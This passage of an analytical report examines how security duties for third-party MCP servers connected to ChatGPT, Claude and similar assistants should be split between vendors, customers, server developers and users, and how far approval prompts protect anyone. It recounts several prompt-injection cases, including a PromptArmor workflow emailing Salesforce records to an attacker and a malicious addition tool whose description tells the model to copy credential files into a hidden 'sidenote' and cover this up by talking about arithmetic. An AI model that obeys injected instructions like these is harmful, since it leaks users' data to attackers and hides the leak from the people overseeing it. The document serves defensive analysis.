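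The last case is **harmful write actions**, such as deleting records, which need not involve a leak. Again, the attack comes from another source, and the custom server may not be at fault.

The fact that vendors neither check nor control third-party servers therefore supports their position in two of the six cases, excessive requests and leaks to a malicious server. It is still true in the other four, but it doesn't explain the harm, which can happen even with an honest server that the vendor has checked thoroughly. In those cases, the allocation of risk has to be justified by the customer's choice and knowledge.

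The vendors' reasons are partly valid, because a company can find out whether strangers can write to its support desk, and it decides whether to connect the desk to ChatGPT. But in three of the four cases the attack comes from outside the custom server, so the customer would have to consider every combination of connected services and predict how the model will react to text nobody has seen yet.

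### Safeguards in the same documents

The vendors do not leave all the protection to the customer. OpenAI does not vet or certify custom servers, but it lists several protections that apply to them:

- It screens prompts that come from the server, blocks known malicious domains and moderates tool calls, both as they happen and afterwards.
- It requires an administrator's approval before new or modified tools become available.
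- It keeps sign-in credentials out of the model's context, which makes them harder to steal through an injection.
- It can immediately disable an app it suspects of being malicious and notify the administrators affected.

OpenAI also trains its models to give trusted instructions priority over text in documents, and monitors app activity for anomalies. Business customers can restrict a tool's inputs, for example by allowing email only to approved domains. OpenAI says its training has "measurably increased resistance" to prompt injection, but the whitepaper gives no measurements, so customers can't use it to estimate the remaining risk.

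Anthropic says Claude has built-in protections that "attempt to block" injections from malicious servers, but still tells users to monitor each tool's inputs and outputs. Microsoft's guide mostly lists steps for the customer, such as allowing only selected tools, requiring approval for risky ones and keeping logs. Google lets administrators add a policy that blocks sensitive data retrieved through a custom server.

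Many of these safeguards work before the data reaches the server, at a stage the vendor controls. When a user adds a remote custom server to Claude, the connection comes from Anthropic's cloud, even in the desktop application. Anthropic also logs the inputs and results of tool calls.

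## The argument that responsibility is shared

Critics of the disclaimers often start from cloud computing, where suppliers and customers have divided security duties for years. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) calls for the same division in AI. According to this trade publication, AI vendors often classify attacks on their products as "social engineering" or user misuse. It concedes that this classification may be technically defensible, but considers it less and less tenable as AI moves into browsers and company workflows.

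Vendors don't reject shared responsibility in principle. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) states that security requires defences at every level and depends on choices by every party. The disagreement is about which duties stay with the vendor after a customer connects a third-party server.

### How the cloud model works

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, publishes one of the best-known versions of this argument, the *Shared Responsibility Model*. It separates security "of" the cloud, which is the supplier's job, from security "in" the cloud, which is the customer's. AWS looks after the buildings, the hardware and the virtualisation layer, which is the software that lets several customers' virtual machines run on one physical computer. A customer who rents a virtual machine maintains its operating system, installs security updates and configures the firewall that AWS provides.

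The division of responsibility depends on the service. For S3, which stores files, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform, so the customer only has to manage the data, its encryption options and access permissions. Some duties fall on both sides. For example, AWS patches its infrastructure and customers patch their own virtual machines.

This division works largely because the boundary is stable. A customer who rents a virtual machine has the same duties from day to day, and the line between the supplier's software and the customer's doesn't depend on what the machine is doing. Customers can also test their side. A firewall rule that blocks a connection blocks it every time, so a customer can check the rule by attempting the connection. AWS supplies compliance documents for its own side, which customers can use in their audits.

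ChatGPT and Claude have a few controls of this kind. For example, a tool that an administrator has switched off stays off. But the model selects which of the remaining tools to call and generates their inputs during the conversation, so the data that leaves can differ from one request to the next. An administrator could test the model with fifty hostile messages and still not know how it would respond to another.

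One feature of the cloud model applies more easily to MCP. AWS is responsible for the layer that stops one customer's machine from reading another's, even though it doesn't write or vouch for the programs its customers run, and some of those customers are malicious.

### The argument in four steps

Critics rarely set out their whole argument. In full, it runs roughly like this:

1. Security duties should follow control, knowledge and the cost of prevention.
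2. The client controls how servers combine, because it decides what enters the model's context and which calls go out.
3. The vendor knows more than most customers about how the model responds to hostile text, and can build a safeguard once for all of them.
4. The vendor therefore keeps duties over approval and data flow, even when the server is a stranger's.

#### Should duties follow control, knowledge and cost?

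Vendors already accept much of the principle that responsibility follows control. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) recommends fitting security guidance to the layers that each party directly controls. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum. OpenAI's data residency guarantee rests on the same principle, since it ends where OpenAI's control ends.

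The principle is harder to apply than it looks, because control, knowledge and the easiest means of prevention can lie with different people. In OpenAI's flight-booking example, the client can withhold the home address, the customer knows whether it is sensitive, and the server's developer could prevent the problem most easily by deleting the field. So the principle doesn't identify one party to blame for a leak, but it can assign each task to someone.

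The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project whose technical steering committee has a co-chair from Anthropic, takes this approach. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) sets the rule that each activity should have exactly one accountable party.

A rival principle is based on consent, and holds the customer responsible because they saw a warning and connected the server anyway. But the customer's consent can't bind the people whose records are in the customer's systems, since nobody asked them. Consent also settles only who bears the loss and doesn't make the leak less likely.

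#### Does the client control how servers combine?

The client is the only component that every combination of servers passes through, and experiments suggest that its design affects whether attacks succeed. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from *Parasites in the Toolchain*, tested malicious servers in three clients with five models, running each attack 15 times for each pairing of client and model. GPT-4o obeyed a hostile tool description in every trial in a client the researchers built with an open-source framework, but in none of the trials in Cursor. When the researchers gave their own client Cursor's standing instructions, the attack succeeded in one trial out of 15.

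The way a client packages outside text can matter too. Hostile instructions in a document from the server fooled Claude Sonnet 4 every time in Claude Desktop, but in only two of 15 trials in the researchers' client. They traced the difference to how the clients passed the document to the model: Claude Desktop sent it as a text file, while their client put it directly into the user's message.

The client only partly explains these results, which come from 2025 models. Cursor's instructions protected GPT-4o, but the other three models the team ran in Cursor followed the same hostile description in at least 93% of trials.

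Other parties also have some control over leaks. A user can switch off approval prompts. A company can route its traffic through a gateway, a program between the client and the servers that filters what passes. The company then shares the vendor's power to stop a leak. The client and the model may also come from different companies. When someone uses an OpenAI model in Cursor, Cursor's maker decides which calls go out and is therefore responsible for data flow, while OpenAI is responsible for how the model behaves.

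The premise therefore holds for ChatGPT and Claude when used as their vendors supply them, although being able to stop a message does not mean being able to recognise it as theft.

#### Does the vendor know more, and can it act more cheaply?

Connecting two business systems used to be a job for engineers, who read the specifications and reviewed the security of the link. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, point out that MCP lets users make the connection themselves. For example, a product manager might connect an assistant to email, customer support, two project trackers and the company's data warehouse. Hostile text in any one of these systems could then cause the assistant to leak data from the others. The same user may think of installing a local server as "connecting my agent to Slack", when it means running third-party code with the user's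 own permissions. GitHub's official server offered more than 90 tools when they wrote, including some that delete files.

The vendor is much better placed than its customers to understand this danger. Anthropic trains Claude to recognise injections, monitors live traffic for attacks and pays outside testers to attack its products. No customer sees attacks across millions of conversations. When the vendor improves a safeguard, every customer benefits, whereas ten thousand customers working separately will repeat the same work, and most will do it badly.

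But the vendor's advantage is limited to its own model and client. The vendor can't see what a remote server does with the data it receives, and the customer knows better which data is sensitive.

Because users lack expertise, Errico and colleagues want to move responsibility to administrators, who would run private lists of approved servers and filter traffic through a gateway. All three work for companies that sell security or MCP products, but the advice is sensible for a large organisation. A freelancer with a Claude subscription has no administrator, so that protection has to come from the vendor's default settings.

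#### What follows for the vendor

The argument supports the view that the vendor should provide approval prompts that show what a call will send, and rules that can stop data from going where it should not. The vendor should also choose safe defaults, because many users will never change them. The argument doesn't make the vendor responsible for a remote server's database, or for every loss that follows from an injection. Data could still leak even if the vendor did all of this, just as an AWS customer can leave a firewall open even when AWS does its part.

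### OpenAI's Agent Builder and the burden on users

In October 2025, a week after OpenAI released Agent Builder, a tool for assembling AI workflows with little or no programming, the security company PromptArmor used it to build a sales assistant for a fictional company. In separate steps, the assistant used MCP tools to read enquiries that strangers had submitted through a Google Form, fetch recent contacts from the company's customer records in Salesforce, and email the prospects through Gmail.

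PromptArmor then submitted an enquiry as an attacker, posing as a business partner who was under a confidentiality agreement and needed the records to finish a deal. The workflow's last step emailed the customer data to the attacker. None of the connected services did anything wrong, and the workflow had every permission it used.

PromptArmor left human approval off because it thought salespeople would probably build such a tool that way, and because people automate this kind of work so they don't have to be involved. It reports one demonstration and no success rate, so the test can't show how often the attack would work, especially on current models.

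In the test, a model that noticed an injection reasoned that it was safe to keep processing the message as long as it did not carry out the instruction itself. It could therefore pass the hostile text word for word to a later step. This matters for dividing responsibility because a customer who arranges the steps on a screen is unlikely to anticipate it, while the company that supplies both the model and the workflow tool can test for it.

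PromptArmor's larger complaint was about the phrase "shared responsibility". In its view, AI companies had gone from protecting users against prompt injection to acknowledging the problem and telling users, "you should implement best practices, best of luck". They were also selling to less technical people, who were the least able to follow that advice.

OpenAI had a reply, since it had already acknowledged the risk and recommended protections. By PromptArmor's account, these were:

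- keeping a human in the loop to approve actions
- using structured outputs, which limit what one step can pass to the next to fixed fields
- using recent models
- keeping untrusted text out of the developer's own instructions to the model
- adding the optional Guardrails filter.

The optional filter did not stop the attack, but some of the other advice looks better. A salesperson asked to approve an email full of other customers' details would have had a fair chance of noticing the problem. A step that could pass on only a name, a company and a budget would have left less room for hostile text.

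CoSAI's framework also partly supports OpenAI's position. When customers build their own agents on a provider's platform, the framework makes the customer responsible for choosing tools and setting the rules for human intervention, and the provider responsible for supplying the mechanisms to intervene. OpenAI supplied an approval step, and PromptArmor chose not to use it.

The difficulty is that approving every email removes much of the reason for automating them, while closing a firewall port in the cloud usually leaves the rest of the system working. Anthropic (2026) itself told the US standards agency NIST that if every action needs approval, "the person might as well do the task directly". A vendor shares little of the responsibility if its main protection works only when the customer gives up most of the product's benefit. OpenAI could have made approval the default whenever a step that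 had read a stranger's text was about to send private records out, which would have left routine replies automatic.

*Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP*, by the British campaign group Privacy International, quotes a warning that advises people to monitor Claude and stop it if it uses data unexpectedly, and similar advice for ChatGPT. The group finds this advice hard to reconcile with a product sold as a way to hand over everyday tasks. It also expects people to grant permanent access out of the same weariness they feel towards cookie banners. In its view, the industry should have worked out who bears the risk of letting AI tools change outside systems before advertising that ability.

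The criticism is slightly unfair to OpenAI, whose warning also lists the company's own protections, including confirmations for high-impact actions and monitoring for injections. But it is right that watching the assistant has limits, since a tool call can finish in a second or two and stopping the assistant afterwards doesn't bring the data back. Even CoSAI, which has many industry contributors, advises in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) that safety should not rest solely on the user, who may not understand frequent security prompts and will tire of them.

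### The browser comparison

Web browsers are a closer parallel than the cloud. A browser opens any address its user types, including sites run by criminals, and people don't expect the browser's maker to be responsible for what those sites do with a credit card number. A custom server resembles a website in this respect.

Browser makers do accept a duty to keep sites apart. Suppose someone has a bank's website open in one tab and a weather site in another. The same-origin policy stops code from the weather site from reading the bank's page, even though both are open in the same browser. The browser labels each page and script with the site it belongs to and checks the labels before it allows access. If a fault let the weather site read the person's bank balance, people would call it a browser vulnerability, and the browser's maker would fix it. The person's choice to visit the weather site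 would be a weak defence for the maker.

Croce and South set up almost the same situation with MCP, except that the client sent the bank balance to the weather server. If the browser analogy holds, the client's vendor is at least partly responsible for that, regardless of who wrote the weather server.

The comparison fails in three places, though, starting with the purpose of the product. People rarely want their bank and a weather site to exchange data, but they connect a calendar, email and Slack to an assistant so that it can use them together. A client that fully isolated every server would be safe, but it would be nearly useless for preparing a meeting.

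A browser can enforce its same-origin rule because data keeps a label showing where it came from. CoSAI points out that a model, by contrast, processes everything as one continuous stream of text. Once the model has read a bank balance and a stranger's message, its next sentence carries no label showing which of them it came from. Some researchers have built systems that track the origin of data outside the model, but this takes much more than copying the browser's rule.

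Separation also doesn't prevent a leak that stays within one server, as in the GitHub case. Websites have a similar problem when an attacker posts a comment containing code and the site runs it in other visitors' browsers. The site's owner is usually at fault, because web developers can reliably make a comment display as harmless text. Sentry and GitHub have no equally reliable way to make a sentence harmless to a model.

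Like a browser maker, a vendor can let customers connect any server and still be responsible for controlling what passes between servers. Full separation is impractical here, so the vendor has to use permissions and rules, which will let through some leaks that a browser would have stopped.

### Moral hazard, gatekeeping and cost

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the loss. If vendors paid for every leak, customers might connect any server that looked useful, and server developers might spend less on security. This is a good objection to making vendors insure everyone, but a much weaker one to requiring them to build controls, since customers would still be responsible for connecting a dubious server or giving it too much access.

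The same reasoning applies to vendors. A company that bears none of the loss from a leak has less reason to choose a default that makes its product slower or more annoying. Anthropic argues that the market mostly corrects this because large companies and regulated industries demand security guarantees before they buy, which may be true of a bank negotiating a contract. But Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no rigorous, standardised way to compare how well agents resist prompt injection, and that nobody independently verifies companies' own tests, which makes it hard for buyers to identify and reward the safer product.

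The gatekeeping objection is that vendors with more responsibility would block servers they had not approved. Anthropic presents open standards as the alternative, since they keep companies competing on the quality and safety of their agents instead of on who controls the connections. The worry is reasonable if vendors must guarantee each server. A duty over data flow is different, because a rule such as "ask before sending customer records to a new destination" applies equally to a stranger's server and to Google's. The Frontier Model Forum describes a middle course in which vendors maintain directories of vetted tools, let customers add others, and test those additions in a sealed environment before giving them access to real data.

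Warnings could still bring back some gatekeeping. *When MCP Servers Attack* recommends giving official or signed servers more trust than community ones. If that means fewer warnings, customers will drift towards the servers of large companies, including the vendor's own. Basing the warnings on what a tool can do would reduce this effect but not remove it, because how far anyone should trust a server depends partly on who runs it.

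The most serious of the three objections is that safeguards take time and effort, mostly from users rather than the vendor's engineers. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of permissions that expire after each task, which would limit the damage from an attack but be a nuisance for someone who wants an assistant to update a calendar from the inbox every day. The forum also reports a proposal to stop any agent from combining private data, untrusted content and outside communication. For an email assistant, that could mean reading messages only from trusted senders, or writing only to approved recipients.

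PromptArmor's sales tool shows why no vendor can set such rules alone. The tool was meant to write to people who had just filled in a form, so a list of approved recipients would have defeated its purpose. The better fix was to keep the Salesforce contacts away from the step that wrote to strangers, if replying to an enquiry didn't require them, and only the customer could know whether it did. OpenAI's part was to make the restriction easy to set, and preferably to suggest it when the customer connected the three services.

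### Who should do what

The table applies the same tests of control, knowledge and cost to the main duties. It also shows who holds each duty in CoSAI's framework and in *When MCP Servers Attack*.

| Duty | Who should hold it | CoSAI | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the data a server receives and keep its customers' data separate | Server developer | No separate role | None; the developer is the attacker |
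| Request only necessary inputs and mark text that outsiders wrote | Server developer | No separate role | None; the developer is the attacker |
| Show what each call will send and ask for approval where it matters | Client vendor | Application developer | Client |
| Provide rules on which data can go where, with safe defaults | Client vendor | Application developer | Client |
| Train the model to resist injections and publish its known weaknesses | Model developer | Model provider | Model developer (training only) |
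| Check listed servers and remove malicious ones | Directory operator | No separate role | Server platform |
| Choose servers for an organisation, classify its data and limit access | Administrator | Deploying organisation | No separate role |
| Choose servers for a personal account and report odd behaviour | User | User (reporting) | User (choosing carefully) |

The administrator's duties depend on the vendor supplying the means to carry them out. Anthropic says in *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* that enterprise administrators can set which connectors their staff may use. An employee who can use only approved connectors should not have to answer for the administrator's choice.

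CoSAI and Zhao's team both assign the main controls over tool calls to whoever supplies the application. CoSAI gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that leaks personal data from a connected database after a prompt injection. It holds the model provider responsible for the model's weakness and for documenting it, and the cloud platform responsible for limiting how far the damage spreads. The application's developer is responsible for the guardrails and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data and deciding what it could access.

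Applying this to a custom server takes some interpretation. CoSAI lists ChatGPT and Claude as finished services. For these, the provider is responsible for safety systems, plugins and orchestration, and the customer is responsible for configuration and data governance. "Plugins" might mean only those the provider supplies, in which case the customer would be responsible for a third-party server. Orchestration is harder to assign to the customer, because it covers how the application uses its tools, whoever wrote them.

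CoSAI's framework has no separate role for the server developer or the directory operator, which is a large gap for MCP. CoSAI fills part of this gap in its MCP paper. It tells server developers to keep customers' data separate, give each tool a single clear purpose and never rely on the model to enforce security. It tells organisations to keep an inventory of their servers and allow only approved ones.

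*When MCP Servers Attack* leaves a different gap by giving server developers no duties, because its subject is malicious servers. It relies on the platforms that distribute servers as the first line of defence. It also recommends that users inspect the source code of local servers, which is unrealistic for most people who install them. Its list of duties for the client is the more demanding of the two, and includes checking outgoing messages for sensitive data. Zhao and colleagues add that even basic safeguards were mostly missing in 2025 and that the boundaries of responsibility were "still unclear".

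Several organisations have since tried to draw those boundaries. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) builds on a scheme that divides 247 control objectives among five roles, from the cloud provider to the AI customer. The Frontier Model Forum's own list does include tool providers.

The sharpest conflict with vendors' terms is over automation. Under OpenAI's terms, people who use its personal agents are responsible for overseeing them and for what they share. CoSAI instead shifts accountability away from users as an agent becomes more independent. The user or organisation is accountable while a person starts every action. Once the agent carries out plans under approval or supervision, the application's developer becomes accountable for its behaviour, and at the highest levels of independence the provider of the agent platform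 shares that accountability. The organisation remains accountable throughout for setting the agent's limits. On this view, a vendor takes on more responsibility when a customer presses its "always allow" button.

CoSAI's framework is voluntary and leaves liability and remedies to contracts and the law. A vendor could accept every duty in the table, fail in one of them, and still owe a customer little or nothing under its current terms.

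## Approval prompts and what they can catch

An approval prompt gives a person the last chance to stop a tool call before data leaves the client. The November 2025 revision of Model Context Protocol's *Specification* lists consent first among its principles. Hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", and users must understand what they are agreeing to, although the protocol itself "cannot enforce" these requirements. The draft overview of the newer, stateless protocol keeps the same wording, and the protocol's July 2026 list of changes has no entry on consent to tool calls.

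The consent principle is weaker than it sounds because its "must" is in lower case. The specification follows a convention from internet standards under which "MUST" and "SHOULD" have formal force only in capitals. "MUST" marks an absolute requirement, and "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that a developer can set aside for a good reason. Capitals appear only in the advice that follows the principle, that developers SHOULD build robust consent flows.

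On its page about tools, Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. It also recommends that clients show the inputs before sending them, to prevent "malicious or accidental data exfiltration". But the page is inconsistent about which calls need a prompt. One passage recommends confirmation for "operations" in general and another only for "sensitive operations", and the page leaves the design of the screen entirely to the client. A vendor could therefore cite the page in support of a client that prompts before every call or one that prompts only before deletions.

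Model Context Protocol is stricter about installation. If a client offers one-click set-up of a local server, it MUST show the exact command it is about to run, without truncation, identify the command as potentially dangerous, and let the user cancel. Tool calls have no equivalent requirement, possibly because a command is usually one line, while a tool's input can be a whole document.

### What one prompt shows

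In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven clients in November 2025 with malicious tools they had written. One tool adds two numbers but also has a third input, a text field called "sidenote". Its description tells the model to read two files that hold credentials, copy their contents into the sidenote, and conceal this by discussing the mathematics of addition.

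The user asks for the sum of 12 and 12. If the model follows the tool's description, it reads the files and writes a tool call with three inputs: the two numbers and a sidenote containing the files' contents. A client that asks for approval then has to display these inputs. In Claude Desktop and Cline (an add-on for code editors), the approval dialog contains all three, but Huang and colleagues found that users had to scroll sideways to read long values. A user who sees two twelves and clicks "Approve" can therefore approve the call without seeing the stolen credentials. The attack worked in Cursor, where the user saw a request to add numbers, with no warning, and the contents of both files were sent in the sidenote. Invariant Labs had reported much the same fault in Cursor's prompt seven months earlier.

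A user who does scroll can catch this attack easily, since adding numbers doesn't require a password file. People can generally judge whether a tool fits their request and whether the text they see belongs in the call. But they can't tell from the prompt whether their own question or a stranger's text led to the call, or what the server's developer will do with the data. Some clients show the full tool description during set-up, but not when the call is about to run. In ChatGPT's developer mode, users can expand a call's details to see its complete input and output, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*.

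The timing of approval prompts is a harder problem than their layout. An approval prompt appears before the call, but a prompt injection through a non-malicious server arrives in the result. For example, a developer who is asked to approve a call that fetches error reports from Sentry sees a legitimate request. If the reports contain a planted instruction, the user's only chance to catch the attack is at the next call, and only if the client requests approval for it.

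Servers can now also put their own interface, such as a form with buttons, inside the conversation. Model Context Protocol (2026) specifies that anything the user starts from such an interface goes through the same consent path as an ordinary tool call. But the server's developer chose the words on the button, and the user may believe they have already decided by the time the client's prompt appears. OpenAI warns administrators about misleading interfaces of this kind.

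### Who has to answer, and when

OpenAI's API, which programmers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products, has the strictest default. It requests approval before it shares any data with a remote MCP server, and each approval covers one call. However, the request goes to the developer's program, which might pass it to a person or answer it automatically. Developers who trust a server can also skip approval for chosen tools or for the whole server, "for reduced latency". The first code example in the guide does so, though only for a public documentation server, and OpenAI recommends keeping approvals when sensitive data is involved. Users of a product built this way may therefore never see a prompt, even though the API requests approval by default.

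ChatGPT is more confusing, because OpenAI's own documents seem to disagree. In its whitepaper of June 2026, OpenAI writes that write operations on custom servers are "designed to always require explicit user confirmation". Some pages later, it lists four levels that an administrator can choose from:

- confirmation before every read and every write
- reads without confirmation, writes with it
- confirmation only before important or potentially sensitive actions
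- broader use of apps, subject to OpenAI's safety and security protections.

"Always" can't be literally true at the third level, where ChatGPT decides which writes are important enough to ask about, or at the fourth. It most likely describes the intended design, which holds at the first two levels but which an administrator can relax. *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's current help page, supports this reading. It says that ChatGPT "may ask" before a write action, depending on the app's permissions, the context and the potential impact, and may block some especially risky actions without offering them for approval. A customer who relies on "always" should therefore check which level their workspace uses.

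Claude Desktop required approval for every call by default when Invariant Labs tested it in 2025, though users could choose "Always Allow" to avoid repeated prompts. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has its own approval policy, which administrators can constrain. OpenAI notes that the controls on custom servers in ChatGPT don't directly govern Codex on the command line or in a code editor, so a company that has set up those controls may not have set any for Codex.

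| Product | Who answers the prompt | When it asks | How it can loosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | The developer's program | Before every call, by default | The developer skips approval for some or all tools |
| ChatGPT developer mode | The user | Before write actions, by default | The user lets ChatGPT remember a choice for the conversation |
| ChatGPT in a company workspace | The user | Depends on the administrator's level | The administrator allows broader use |
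| Claude Desktop (2025) | The user | Before every call, by default | The user selects "Always Allow" |
| Codex | The user | Depends on the approval policy and the tool's labels | The user or administrator changes the policy |

### Read actions and the labels behind them

Several of these settings treat reads as safer than writes, which is reasonable for preventing deleted files but not for preventing leaks. In an example from OpenAI, a web page contains instructions for the model to look up a customer in the company's records and put the customer's email address in a URL. When the model fetches that URL, the email address appears in the site owner's logs. Both requests only retrieve information, so a client that requires approval only for writes would not have prompted the user.

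An ordinary search can also reveal a secret through its search terms. If an employee asks an assistant to search a legal database for cases similar to a dispute their company has not yet made public, the company has told the database's owner about the dispute.

The client also has to identify which actions are reads, and it usually gets this information from the server. MCP has four behavioural labels, or "annotations", for a tool: whether it is read-only, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to repeat, and whether it reaches an "open world" of outside content. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer mode respects the read-only label and treats a tool without one as a write action. Codex uses the labels too. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026), on Daniel Vaughan's blog, argues that without the labels a coding agent would have to ask about everything or assume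 that everything is safe.

That benefit depends on the server being honest. Missing labels cause extra prompts, but a dishonest developer can make the prompts go away by marking a data-stealing tool as read-only. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem when the labels were still a proposal, asking how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore labels from untrusted servers. Model Context Protocol recounts that the maintainers compromised by letting each client decide which servers to trust.

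In practice, most clients treat a server as trusted once the user installs it, so the first click matters more than most users would guess. Someone who accepts ChatGPT's risk warning and adds a stranger's server also, in effect, lets the stranger's labels determine when ChatGPT will ask for approval again.

Even when all four labels are accurate, none of them covers what data the server's developer keeps, which matters most for privacy. OpenAI tells developers that they can label a tool as closed to the open world if it is limited to a private account, even when an outside company hosts the service. A note-taking service could correctly label its search tool as read-only and closed while its owner stored every query.

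The maintainers know the labels are limited. Five proposals for new ones were open in March 2026, including one on trust and sensitivity that GitHub and OpenAI wrote jointly. A label for tools that bring in text from outsiders, for example, would let a client prompt the user more often once the model had read such text. The server would still supply that label, however. Model Context Protocol lists how labels should interact with trust and human approval among the open questions for the group working on them.

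### When the tool changes after approval

A user approves a tool as it is at the time, but the server can change it later, as the fact-of-the-day server did in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp experiment. The July 2026 specification still allows a server's list of tools to change over time. A server that has declared support for change notices SHOULD send them to clients that have subscribed. These notices help clients keep up with changes by an honest developer, but they offer little protection against a dishonest one, who would have to announce the attack. The specification's page on tools doesn't require the client to ask the user for approval again after a change.

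ChatGPT goes well beyond the specification here. When an administrator approves a custom server for a workspace, ChatGPT stores a "frozen" snapshot of its tools and their inputs. Later changes have no effect until an administrator reviews and publishes them. ChatGPT shows changes to existing actions side by side with the old version and leaves new actions off by default. This would have stopped the fact server's trick if the administrator had read the new description and recognised the instruction in it.

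If the live server no longer matches the snapshot, calls can fail, and OpenAI doesn't proactively notify administrators that an app needs review. An administrator may learn of the change from colleagues whose assistant has stopped working, and may then be under pressure to finish the security review quickly. For apps in general, OpenAI also describes a setting that turns on new actions automatically. ChatGPT selects this setting when an administrator allows all of an app's read actions or all of its actions.

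OpenAI's API offers more limited protection. It doesn't fetch the list of tools again while the list is in the model's context, so the definitions normally stay fixed during a conversation. A new conversation starts with the server's current list. If the developer has turned off approval for a particular tool, a rewritten tool with the same name would presumably skip approval too.

A client cannot prevent changes to the code behind a remote tool. A developer can start selling the data a tool receives without changing the tool's name, description or inputs. The tool's definition would still match the client's snapshot and the approval prompt would look the same, so even a careful user would have no reason to refuse.

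### Do people catch bad calls?

The client comparison shows in detail what approval prompts display but provides very little evidence of how people respond to them. Huang and colleagues ran four attacks on each of the seven clients: file theft, a tool that records the user's other tool calls, a disguised link, and a script downloaded from the internet. They classed 16 of the 28 combinations as safe, seven as partly successful and five as unsafe. Cursor failed all four tests, and Cline ran the downloaded script when the researchers explicitly instructed it to.

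The approval prompts had little to do with the 16 safe results. In three clients, the file theft failed because the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to read the files. Two others passed the disguised-link test because they run in a text-only terminal, which can't hide a web address behind other words. When the researchers rated how well users could see a tool's inputs, only Cline scored "high", four clients scored "partial", and Cursor and Langflow scored "low". Even Cline's rating is doubtful, because the same paper describes users having to scroll sideways in its dialog.

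The comparison also doesn't fully control for the model. Huang and colleagues say that every client except Google's Gemini CLI used the same one, but their list of versions shows Cursor running several models on its default setting and Langflow running an older Claude model. Some of Cursor's poor results may therefore be due to the model. All the clients have also had a year of updates since.

The bigger limitation is that the researchers approved the prompts themselves. They assume approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them, rather than measuring it. The assumption is plausible. Suppose someone approves 40 tool calls a day, and one call in 10,000 is malicious. They will see a malicious call about once every 250 working days, and by then they will have learned from roughly 9,999 harmless calls that "Approve" is the right answer. Reading every prompt closely for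 ten seconds would take nearly seven minutes a day, with no visible benefit for most of a year. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any rare attack, and better warnings don't change it unless they appear for only some calls.

GitHub's server has a read-only mode that prevents an assistant from changing anything, and about 17% of users turn it on, according to Model Context Protocol. Many of the others presumably need their assistant to make changes, but this limited evidence still suggests that an optional restriction won't protect most people.

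According to Propelex, however, a confirmation prompt stopped some of the fake Sentry reports. A prompt that appears rarely, and for something unusual, interrupts the attack at the right moment, though a developer in a hurry might still approve the action.

The MCP maintainers describe a calendar attack that shows where an approval prompt belongs. Researchers put hostile instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. The assistant read the event through an MCP calendar server, and it also had a tool that could run code on the user's computer. A prompt before reading the calendar would be useless, because users who had just asked about their day would approve it. The maintainers call the code tool the "linchpin" of the attack. The prompt belongs before that tool runs, because an ordinary user has a fair chance of finding it odd when a question about meetings leads to a request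 to run a program.

None of these tests measures how often ordinary users refuse a harmful call, a figure that would settle much of this argument. Until someone measures it, a vendor can't reasonably treat the approval prompt as a dependable barrier. The prompt gives users a chance to notice something, and how likely they are to notice depends on how the vendor designs it.

### Agents that run unattended

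Approval works differently for agents that run unattended. ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, which companies build for their staff, don't follow the app permissions that apply to ordinary ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI explains that the person who builds the agent decides which actions it can take and when its users have to approve them. Suppose a sales manager builds an agent that answers enquiries overnight and turns approval off, as PromptArmor did in its Agent Builder test. A colleague whose customer records the agent uses has not approved anything, and the manager approved a type of action weeks earlier, without seeing any of the messages.

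That isn't necessarily careless. People who build autonomous agents tend to regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing, which means running the agent in a closed environment where it can do limited damage. The MCP maintainers describe these builders as one of two camps among their users. The other is large companies that want more labels and control. If the sandbox works, it protects better than a tired person clicking "Approve", but the builder's early consent adds nothing to that protection.

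Another approach is to let an agent work alone but take away its write actions. ChatGPT's deep research, which spends a long time gathering material for a report, can use custom servers only to search and fetch. A hijacked agent therefore can't email a customer list to a stranger through one of those servers, but it could still leak data as in OpenAI's example, where the stolen email address went out inside a web request.

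A developer could also let an agent finish its routine work overnight and hold unusual calls until someone arrives in the morning. OpenAI's API already makes this possible by treating each approval as a separate item that the developer's program can answer. The user would then read perhaps three prompts instead of three hundred. Choosing which calls to hold is difficult and requires rules, applied without a human, about which data may go where.

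When one of OpenAI's Dots acts while its owner is asleep, the owner can provide the oversight OpenAI expects under its terms only by choosing the agent's permissions beforehand, which limits what can leak, and reading its records afterwards, which reveals what has leaked. Neither is approval of a particular call, so after a leak a vendor can't claim that the user approved the call by doing either.

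### When a click fairly moves responsibility

If ChatGPT shows an employee that it is about to send a client's home address to a flight-booking server, and the employee reads this and approves, the employee has made the decision to share the address. They knew what the data was and where it was going, and they could have refused and typed the booking themselves. The vendor met its responsibility by showing them the request. The server's developer still has to protect the address after it arrives, because the employee's agreement to the booking did not cover careless storage.

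With the addition tool, by contrast, the user approved what looked like a sum. Vendors might reply that anyone who scrolled could have seen the sidenote. That is a fair answer when the user is a security engineer testing an unknown server, but a weak one for everyone else, because the vendor chose the width of the box. A client that can highlight a misspelt word can also put a long, unexpected text field at the top of a prompt.

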